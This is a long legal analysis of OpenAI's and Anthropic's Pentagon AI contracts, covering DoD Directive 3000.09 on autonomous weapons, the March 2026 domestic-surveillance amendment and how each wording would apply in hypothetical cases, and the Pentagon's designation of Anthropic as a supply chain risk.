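Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the obvious place to look for a requirement of human control. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen, although software may find, track and rank possible targets.

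The directive bans neither type. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

Human judgment may differ from human control. A commander who releases armed drones over a valley for one hour has exercised judgment, but nobody controls which vehicles the drones attack. The department could argue that no rule requires human control in such a case, so the contract's ban doesn't apply. OpenAI would reply that the ban may cover nothing if the directive doesn't count as requiring human control, and that courts avoid readings that leave a term without effect. That argument is weaker for a contract negotiated in three days. Even if OpenAI won the point, senior officials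 would still decide how much judgment is appropriate.

The directive is firmer on testing and approval. The department must verify a weapon's hardware and software, test it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and test it again after changes. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

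The approval rule doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need. The directive as a whole excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which are probably a more natural military use for a language model than missiles are.

### Who can change the directive

The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version as deputy secretary. It replaced a directive that Ash Carter issued in 2012, when he was deputy secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

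President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026, about three months after OpenAI signed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the short deadline and warned in a letter obtained by DefenseScoop that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

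Congress could prevent the department from changing parts of the directive on its own by writing them into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety tests with Congress. The bill also mentions human judgment but doesn't specify what that would involve.

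### The law at signing or the law at the time of use

OpenAI had expected to be asked what happens if the government changes the rules. It wrote that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department must keep to today's standards even if the government later relaxes them. In this report's terms, OpenAI was claiming a fixed reference. In a question session on X, a user asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law at the time of the action. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered that OpenAI "intended it to mean" the law at signing.

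Howard and Versweyveld argue that the wording doesn't tie "lawful" to the law as it stood on February 27, 2026, and the text mostly supports them. Whether a purpose is lawful depends on the law when someone pursues it. The phrase "in any case where" also points to each case as it comes up. And if "lawful" meant lawful on that date, the contract would still permit a use that Congress banned a year later, which neither side can have wanted. OpenAI needs the contract to require every use to satisfy both the old rules and the new ones. Parties can agree to that, but nothing in the published paragraphs expresses it.

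California's *Swenson* decision on later laws and New York's *Ellington* decision on later affiliates both interpreted contracts as of the date of signing, which helps OpenAI somewhat. A federal court could find these decisions persuasive but wouldn't have to follow them. The California rule also mainly protects people from duties they never agreed to. In OpenAI's contract, the parties chose to let the law determine what the customer may do, which is a better reason to expect the permitted uses to change when the law does.

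Parties can use a freezing clause, also called a stabilisation clause, to specify that only the law on the date of signing applies. Such clauses appear mostly in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld take their existence as evidence that contractual references to law normally include later changes, since otherwise nobody would need the clause. This is suggestive at best, because lawyers also write clauses just to remove doubt. One sentence would have been enough to freeze the law and policy in OpenAI's contract: "'Applicable law' and 'Department policy' mean the law and policy in force on February 27, 2026."

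Mulligan's answer is weak evidence of what the contract means. Mulligan gave it after the parties had signed, and an intention doesn't count if the department had no reason to know of it. Emails from the negotiations in which OpenAI explained its reading would be much better evidence.

By March 2, when OpenAI announced new wording on domestic surveillance, it had already published its interpretation of the original paragraphs. OpenAI could therefore also argue that the department had reason to know how the company read those paragraphs and agreed to amend the contract anyway. The department could answer that it was agreeing to new wording about surveillance, not to a blog post about the old wording. I expect most judges would find that answer convincing, unless the amendment restated the whole contract.

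### Can the government promise to keep to an old rule?

Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a freezing clause would have worked, because the government cannot contract away its power to legislate. They rely mainly on two Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & N. R. Co. v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had settled an injury claim in 1871 by giving the Mottleys free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring the Mottleys' passes, and the Court refused to enforce the settlement.

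In *Mottley*, the 1906 law made it illegal for the railroad to keep its promise. A looser weapons directive would allow the Pentagon to test weapons less, but the department could still legally test them as before. A customer can always promise not to do something the law allows, and a use restriction is only worth having if it makes such a promise. *Mottley* would matter if Congress ordered the department to do something it had promised OpenAI not to do.

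*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is closer, because the government had made the promise. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, which left the merged banks insolvent. The banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld say the Court took this to include future statutes. They see a direct parallel with the phrase "consistent with applicable law".

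The parallel supports a moving reference, but it is imperfect because the banks had promised to obey rules they did not make. The Pentagon makes many of the rules it has promised OpenAI it will follow, so a moving reference lets it change its obligations by changing those rules.

*Winstar* also suggests that a freezing clause could have a practical effect. The new accounting law stood, but the government was liable for damages for breaking its promise to the banks. Justice Souter wrote that a contract "to adjust the risk of subsequent legislative change" leaves the government's power to legislate intact. OpenAI could therefore have asked the department to follow the 2023 rules and accept liability for any breach, without limiting Congress.

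OpenAI would still face two obstacles. First, Justice Scalia wrote separately in *Winstar* that governments do not ordinarily agree to curtail their powers, so a court would want clear words showing that the government had done so. Second, under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable when its "public and general acts" happen to interfere with its own contracts. A statute that applies to everyone is such an act. The Pentagon's revision of its own weapons policy is harder to describe that way, although the president's order to revise it would help the government's case. A later section covers what OpenAI could recover.

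### The date attached to the directive

OpenAI's best argument for a fixed reference is the third sentence of the first paragraph. It cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" as requiring that AI in systems with full or partial autonomy "undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment.

Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as describing the current directive without creating a duty under the contract. The word "per" fits that reading, since it can mean "according to". But "must" expresses obligation, and the sentence appears among the limits on what the department may do. If it only described a policy the department already had to follow, it would add nothing to the contract.

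The date also helps OpenAI. The number alone identifies Directive 3000.09, so the obvious reason to add a date is to specify a version. By adding it, the parties followed part of the court's advice in *Northrop Grumman*, but they left out any express words of incorporation. The department could answer that officials routinely cite directives with their dates without intending to specify a version. Even thezvi, who is very confident that the contract's other references to law are not fixed, can see a case that this one is.

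Even a fixed reference would give OpenAI little. The contract's sentence repeats only the directive's testing requirement, so a court might well hold that the parties adopted that requirement and not the rules on human judgment or senior approval. A weapon that passes its tests may then be used. OpenAI might gain slightly because the directive covers only weapon systems, while the contract's sentence refers to "systems". On a generous reading, the department would also have to test AI in unarmed drones.

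The date also weakens OpenAI's position on the second paragraph, which covers intelligence work. That paragraph requires the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333 and "applicable DoD directives". The years in the statutes' names do not specify a version. A judge would probably infer that these references include later changes, because the parties knew how to date a reference when they wanted to.

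The limits in that paragraph are weak in other ways. The department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost any internal procedure counts as a constraint. The contract also rules out using it for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act", which restricts the military's role in policing, "and other applicable law". Because the exception covers whatever the law permits, the clause forbids only what is already illegal.

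### If the Pentagon loosens the directive in 2027

Suppose the department rewrites the directive in 2027 so that a weapon needs only simulated tests before deployment. An army unit wants to connect OpenAI's system to a group of armed drones that choose and attack vehicles without anyone approving each target. Senior officials have approved the weapon, and no statute forbids it. The result depends on which of three terms the contract contains:

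- **Moving reference:** "Customer shall test weapons as Directive 3000.09 requires at the time of use."
- **Fixed reference:** "Customer shall test weapons as Directive 3000.09 required on January 25, 2023."
- **Express ban:** "Customer shall not use the system to choose or attack targets unless a person approves each one, whether or not law or policy requires approval."

| | Simulated tests only, before the change | Simulated tests only, after the change | Realistic tests, after the change |
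|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference | Breach | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixed reference | Breach | Breach | Allowed |
| Express ban | Breach | Breach | Breach |

With the fixed reference, OpenAI gets a round of realistic testing, which could prevent accidents. The express ban is the only one of the three that keeps the system out of the drones, and the only one that matches the company's red line.

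If the department tightened the directive instead, citing the latest version would serve OpenAI better than citing the 2023 version, because the contract would then include the stricter tests. A provider that wants both advantages can ask for the contract to cite the directive "as of January 25, 2023, or as later amended, whichever is stricter".

### Protections outside the wording

OpenAI lists several protections besides the quoted paragraphs. It provides the models only through the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. It runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people use the models). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and the company can terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms.

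The cloud limit gives OpenAI real power because the company can switch the model off, but the limit may not rule out autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. However, the directive's definition doesn't depend on where the software runs. A model in a data centre that chose targets for drones over a radio link would still be directing an autonomous weapon, although delays and jamming would make this unattractive. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought a cloud limit made no difference, because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

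If the contract permits all lawful purposes, OpenAI may be in breach when a classifier in its safety stack blocks a lawful request. According to thezvi, this worry is why both sides in the Anthropic dispute cared so much about the wording. OpenAI writes that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the contract paragraphs it quoted don't mention a safety stack. The company needs a term that lets it refuse lawful requests, and ideally an order-of-precedence clause that puts this term above the general permission.

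OpenAI's right to terminate the contract has a similar weakness. OpenAI describes it as a response to violations of the contract, so it depends on what the contract restricts. If the department uses the system in a lawful way that OpenAI finds appalling, there may be no violation and therefore no right to terminate.

The June 2026 memorandum could further weaken these protections. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade "or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system on which the military depends. The phrase about knowledge and approval may apply only to modifying a system, in which case a classifier that blocks a military request appears to be forbidden outright. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI could keep any classifier that the government had approved. The White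 House also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. The memorandum doesn't change OpenAI's existing contract, but it does set out terms for the department to seek in the next one.

### Other companies' agreements

OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Elon Musk's xAI also signed a contract for classified work, according to thezvi, who gives none of its wording. Other vendors' contracts will probably contain much the same general permission under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, so they will differ in their exceptions and in the provider's technical control.

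OpenAI's exceptions changed within days. The wording it announced on March 2 concerns domestic surveillance and names commercially purchased data, which the February paragraphs did not mention. The published addition does not change the weapons clause.

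## The amendment on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's Pentagon contract

On March 2, 2026, three days after they signed, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences about the surveillance of Americans to their contract. Critics had complained that the February wording let the department buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and use OpenAI's system to analyse it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the hurried deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new wording forbids some surveillance that the law allows, which the February wording hardly did. How much it forbids depends on several words that intelligence agencies use more narrowly than other people do.

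### Surveillance that the law allows

Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, who sell the data on, often to the government. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data collected from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff need only internal approval to search the records. The ACLU and CDT, two civil-liberties groups, describe the practice in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

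No statute clearly forbids these purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain records from communications companies, but it doesn't cover brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone company. The DIA considers that decision "narrow" and says it doesn't address purchases. Laperruque, who works for one of the two groups, wrote in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that no court had ruled on the purchases by March 2026.

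Agencies also obtain Americans' messages through "incidental" collection, which means gathering one person's messages, not necessarily by accident, while targeting somebody else. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government target foreigners abroad and require American companies to hand over those foreigners' communications. The ACLU and CDT point out that the government has nearly 300,000 such targets and gathers hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who were in touch with a target. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

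FISA's definition of "electronic surveillance", in the U.S. Code's *§ 1801. Definitions*, covers four activities:

- acquiring the contents of a known American's communications by intentionally targeting that person in the United States
- acquiring, inside the United States, the contents of wire communications to or from anyone there, without the consent of any party
- intentionally acquiring radio communications when everyone involved is in the United States
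- using a surveillance device in the United States to acquire other information for monitoring

All four concern acquiring information with a device, and all but the second apply only where people can reasonably expect privacy and the police would need a warrant. Buying a file from a broker doesn't obviously fit any of them, and neither does searching a file the government already has.

### From "unconstrained monitoring" to "domestic surveillance"

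The February sentence banned only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and only "as consistent with these authorities". It did little to restrict the use of purchased data, because the DIA's approval step would probably have counted as a constraint. The department could also deny that purchased data is private, since under its 2016 manual on intelligence activities, anything the public can buy or subscribe to counts as "publicly available".

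The first of the March sentences, which I will call the ban, bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of "U.S. persons and nationals". It opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. The second, the clarification, states that "the Department understands" the ban to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

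The department can therefore no longer defend a search by pointing to an approval form or arguing that the data was for sale. But OpenAI describes the new sentences as additions, so the February sentence apparently remains in the contract. The department could argue that this sentence's ban on unconstrained monitoring implies permission for constrained monitoring. OpenAI would answer that the later, more specific wording prevails, and would probably be right, but deleting the old sentence would have avoided the argument.

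### What the qualifiers do

Some of the March wording has a statutory definition, but the words that matter most don't.

| Wording | Statutory definition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| "U.S. persons" | FISA: citizens, permanent residents, and certain companies and associations | Leaves out people in the United States on visas or without legal status |
| "nationals" | Immigration law: citizens and a few others, such as most people born in American Samoa | Adds a small group |
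| "surveillance" | FISA defines only "electronic surveillance" | May leave out searches of data already held |
| "domestic" | None in FISA | May leave out Americans abroad |
| "tracking", "monitoring" | None in FISA | May require watching someone over time |
| "personal or identifiable information" | None in FISA | May leave out location trails without names |
| "intentionally", "deliberate" | None in FISA, although it uses "intentionally" | May leave out Americans whose data comes in with other people's |

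FISA's definitions are written for the statute and don't automatically apply to a contract. But the ban names FISA, and courts tend to give technical words their technical meaning when both parties work in the field. The seller in the chicken case made a similar argument when it relied on the government regulations behind the contract's grading term.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the ban would add nothing to a contract that permits only lawful uses. OpenAI's best argument against this reading is the clarification's reference to purchased data. The department believes that it may lawfully buy Americans' data, so the reference would have almost no effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance.

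A statement from OpenAI weakens this argument. A user on X asked the company's Katrina Mulligan whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that it "has no legal authority to do this", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), which cites government documents that contradict her. If OpenAI thought such analysis was illegal, the Pentagon can say that both sides meant only to restate the law.

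The word "intentionally" applies to how somebody uses the system, not to how the department got the data. An officer who types in an American's name can't avoid the ban by showing that the original collection was incidental. The word matters more when an officer knows a dataset includes Americans but isn't looking for them. In American tort law, people intend the results they are substantially certain to cause, and on that view the officer intends to monitor the Americans too. Under FISA, an agency can know it will gather Americans' messages without "intentionally targeting" them. A judge could choose either sense, though the reference to FISA favours the second, which is the department's reading.

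Officials have relied on such words before. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely did.

Critics have also objected to the phrase "the Department understands", because the parties could have written "this prohibits". The phrase worries me less, because the department has signed a statement of what it takes the ban to mean and would struggle to argue for a narrower meaning later. The greater risk for OpenAI is that a court treats the clarification as a complete account of the ban, and so applies it only to "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring.

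The ban does not protect a foreign student in Chicago, who is not a U.S. person, so the department may track the student's phone if the law allows it. An American living in Paris is a U.S. person, but surveillance there may not count as "domestic". The clarification omits the word "domestic", which slightly strengthens the American's claim to protection, but the clarification only explains a ban that does contain the word.

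### Searching purchased data for a named American

Suppose an officer at a regional military command asks the system where a named woman in Ohio took her phone during May. The department bought her location records from a broker. OpenAI would say the officer deliberately tracked an American by using commercially acquired information, which is almost exactly what the clarification describes.

The department's best reply is that any surveillance happened when somebody collected the data. The government has long said that searching information it already holds isn't surveillance, as Laperruque explains. But the clarification covers "use" as well as "procurement", and following someone's movements for a month is tracking in any ordinary sense. OpenAI should win this case, though it would probably have lost under the February wording.

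The amendment is harder to apply to a single question. If the officer asks only whether the woman was at a particular mosque on one evening, the department can argue that tracking and monitoring require watching someone over time.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard it as surveillance to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. The Intercept disclosed that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The clarification resolves his objection for commercial data but doesn't mention federal records, so a dossier built entirely from those records could fall outside the ban.

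### Looking for patterns in bulk data

Suppose the department buys location data from an app with users worldwide and asks the system to find phones that regularly travel between two foreign naval bases. U.S. Special Operations Command bought such data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if just 1% of those users were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans.

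OpenAI could argue that the department knows the Americans are there and chooses to analyse their records anyway. The absence of names wouldn't matter much, because the clarification covers "identifiable" information and a few points of someone's location history are usually enough to identify them. But the department would probably win, because the clarification mentions buying and using data only as examples of how it might monitor Americans. Only deliberate monitoring is prohibited, and here the department is looking for foreign sailors.

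OpenAI's case is much stronger if the search covers places where most people are Americans. The department might ask the system to check every phone in several Texas border counties for unusual travel. It would then be choosing to monitor a population it knows is mostly American, and monitoring can be "deliberate" without singling out anyone by name. The department would reply that it was looking for foreign smugglers. I think OpenAI would have the better argument, though a judge who follows FISA's idea of targeting could disagree.

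A search for foreigners can also lead to an American. If the system flags a phone near the naval bases and the officer asks who owns it, the owner may turn out to be a tourist from Ohio. Asking where else the tourist has been would then be much like the search for the named woman. The original search is still permitted, so the ban applies only after the system has singled out the tourist.

### Searching foreign intelligence for an American's messages

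In the third case, an analyst asks the system to find an American journalist's messages among communications that the government lawfully collected from foreigners under Section 702. Most people would call this surveillance of the journalist. OpenAI could add that the clarification treats the use of stored data as a form of surveillance, and that the word "including" makes purchased data only an example.

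The department has better arguments here than in the other two cases. The ban refers to FISA, whose definition of electronic surveillance covers acquiring communications, not searching them afterwards. The parties also mentioned the "use" of data only for commercially acquired data, so they knew how to cover stored information when they wanted to. The New York court reasoned the same way in the Long Island land case. I expect a court would side with the department, but I'm not very confident.

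A change in the law could make the dispute unnecessary. Civil-liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant for these searches when it restores Section 702. If Congress agreed, a search without one would be unlawful and therefore outside the contract's general permission, at least if changes in the law apply to the contract. As of November 18, it was unclear whether the annual defence bill would restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

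### Did the amendment close the gap?

OpenAI says the amendment "makes explicit that our tools will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance", a summary that leaves out the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance and said the update addressed them.

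Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the surveillance wording was significantly better than before. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, agreed that it was better but thought the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the references to intention were a "get out of jail free card".

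These views conflict less than they seem to. The amendment is a real improvement for someone whose name an officer searches for in a database of purchased location data. It does much less for the million people whose records are collected in bulk, and perhaps nothing for the journalist.

Other terms of the contract could change these results, and most of them remain secret. A lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contract documents in September 2026, but the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Another document asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this document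 was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause. If such a clause were in force, OpenAI would find it harder to justify blocking a surveillance request whose legality under the contract was unclear.

### Keeping out the NSA

OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. This could matter more than the wording of the ban, because the NSA runs the Section 702 programme. Excluding the agency would prevent many searches like the one for the journalist's messages, regardless of how a court defined surveillance.

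Neither of the published March sentences contains this exclusion. If it exists only as an assurance outside the contract, OpenAI may be unable to enforce it, particularly if the contract includes a clause making it the complete agreement. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that a real restriction would be in the contract, not a tweet.

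The exclusion may also be easy to remove. OpenAI says on its website that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", but Altman described this as a "follow-on modification" to the existing one. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

It is also unclear whether the exclusion depends on who uses the system or on what they use it for. According to Brown, Mulligan said that the contract doesn't cover intelligence work under Title 50 of the U.S. Code. But *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the DIA does some of its work under Title 10, which governs the military. An exclusion of intelligence agencies would bar the DIA from using the system at all, whereas one limited to Title 50 work would let it analyse purchased data in support of a military operation.

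Excluding agencies would still leave intelligence work elsewhere in the department. The February text has a paragraph on "intelligence activities", which suggests that the parties expected some. Laperruque asks whether an excluded agency could have another part of the department run its searches, or use the system through a joint task force. An exclusion of "intelligence agencies" also may not cover U.S. Cyber Command, because it is a military command. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that the command had its own $3.5 million contract with OpenAI when the company announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, previously led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

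### A tighter wording and what it would cost

OpenAI could have asked for this clause instead:

"Customer shall not use the system to search or analyse information about a U.S. person that Customer bought or obtained through intelligence collection, even if the law permits this, unless a court has authorised surveillance of that person or the person has consented. Before analysing a dataset that mixes such information with other people's, Customer shall mask every record that it can reasonably identify as a U.S. person's."

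Under this wording, OpenAI would only have to show what the officer searched for and where the data came from, not what the officer intended or whether the search counted as "surveillance". Without a court order or consent, the department could not search for the woman in Ohio or the journalist. It could still look for patterns around the naval bases, but only after masking the records it could recognise as Americans'. "Customer" would mean the whole department, so an agency could not avoid the clause by asking another office to run the search.

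The department would give up some useful work. If kidnappers took an American abroad, analysts could not search purchased phone data for the victim until a court acted. An exception for threats to life would solve this, and FISA already has one in its rules on keeping some Americans' messages. Masking would also take time and reduce accuracy. A phone that spends every night in Ohio is easy to classify, but an American's phone in Berlin looks like any other. Masking could also hide an American who was working for a foreign government. The clause leaves out ordinary personnel records because otherwise the department could not use the system for its own payroll.

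The department would probably object more strongly to giving up searches that Congress has left legal. A less burdensome alternative would keep the March text, delete "intentionally" and "deliberate", and add one definition: "'Surveillance' includes searching or analysing information already held, however acquired." This would require no court order or masking but would still forbid both searches for named Americans. OpenAI says the department shares its commitment to keeping the tools out of domestic surveillance. Asking for that definition before signing would have been a good way to find out which searches the department had in mind.

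## Anthropic's two prohibitions and the Pentagon's refusal to accept them

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, banned two military uses even where the law allowed them: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those bans for about two years. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and when Anthropic refused, it declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have reviewed that decision under different statutes and reached opposite results, neither of which depended on what the bans mean.

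### The military usage policy

The fullest public account is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judgment Judge Lin issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always contained the two prohibitions.

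Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included software that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. The government did not dispute any of this in court.

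Anthropic could therefore sue over a breach or decline to supply the next model, but only if somebody told it about the breach. Even then it might have had trouble suing the department, because the platform companies had made the promise. If one of them had left the bans out of its contract with the department, Anthropic might have had a claim only against that company. A right to have a security-cleared auditor inspect the risk scores would have made the bans easier to enforce without showing Anthropic any classified prompts.

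### What the two bans cover

Lin took the description of the bans from a declaration by Anthropic's chief science officer and did not reproduce the full policy, which may contain definitions or exceptions. The description has none of the qualifiers in OpenAI's contract, such as "intentionally" or "consistent with applicable laws", so the department could not defend a banned use by showing it was legal.

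However, Anthropic's ban covers only "mass" surveillance, so it probably permits an officer to trace one named woman's phone for a month, which OpenAI's amendment forbids. If the officer checked every phone in several Texas counties, Anthropic could show a violation much more easily than OpenAI could, because it would not have to prove that the officer meant to monitor Americans. The phrase does not specify whether monitoring 50 people, or 5,000, counts as "mass" surveillance. It also does not specify whether "Americans" means citizens or everyone who lives in the United States.

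The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, gives the clearest example of lethal autonomous warfare: Claude would identify a military target, determine that the conditions for attacking it were satisfied and launch the strike, all on its own. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve is probably outside the ban. A weapon that an officer only supervises is harder to classify. The Pentagon's directive counts it as autonomous, and a judge might adopt that definition. But Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the ban as covering "fully autonomous weapons". If Anthropic used "fully" in the negotiations, the department could argue that supervised weapons were allowed.

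Paraphrases can widen a ban as well as narrow it. In the opening of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Judge Katsas referred to a prohibition on "domestic surveillance", without the word "mass". That wording would cover the search for the woman's phone.

### From the first drafts to the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Between December 4 and March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

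On January 9, while negotiations continued, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts to buy AI services. One of its headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Any exception Michael granted Anthropic would now depart from a rule his superior had set for all suppliers. Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the company's proposals on January 15. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it preferred.

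Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

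Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department the same day.

Negotiations continued even after Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Anthropic was a security risk. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin's judgment does not quote the drafts, so it is unclear which side had changed its position, but the email suggests that Michael thought some wording could satisfy both.

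### Case-by-case exceptions

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. One of his complaints was that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he meant a meeting on December 4, when Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

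An exception of this kind makes a ban less strict but gives the provider more to decide. Suppose an officer must approve every target for a group of armed drones, and the enemy begins to jam the radio link. Under a flat ban, the officer may not let the drones choose their own targets and has no reason to call Anthropic. With the exception, the officer may let them if somebody at Anthropic agrees in time, which means a private company decides about a strike in progress. Michael's objection to that is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the ban.

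The parties could have avoided the telephone call by writing the exceptions in advance, for example "except to defend against an attack in progress, on the order of a general or admiral". The department would then decide whether the exception applied. Anthropic would have to trust the department's judgment, but it already did so for the bans themselves, because it could not see how the department used Claude.

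### The quarrel over an operation

Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although the company's terms of service "clearly permitted" it. He later traced this to a remark that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. The government's records do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the task's morality or legality, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

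The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what is apparently the same episode. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the prohibitions barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

The two sides probably had little to dispute legally, since Michael thought the contract permitted the use and Amodei did not object to it. But a commander needs an answer before the operation, and here the reassurance came only after somebody at Anthropic had raised a doubt. The contract could have reduced this problem by defining the bans more precisely and naming one person at Anthropic to speak for the company about them, so that a stray remark to a vendor would not have counted as the company's position.

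### The arguments for and against a supplier's limits

The department's main argument is that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", decisions he said belong to the president and the American people. Congress and the courts already set legal limits on the military, and on this view a company that adds its own is making a decision that belongs to the public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the more practical argument that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about whether a critical system will be available.

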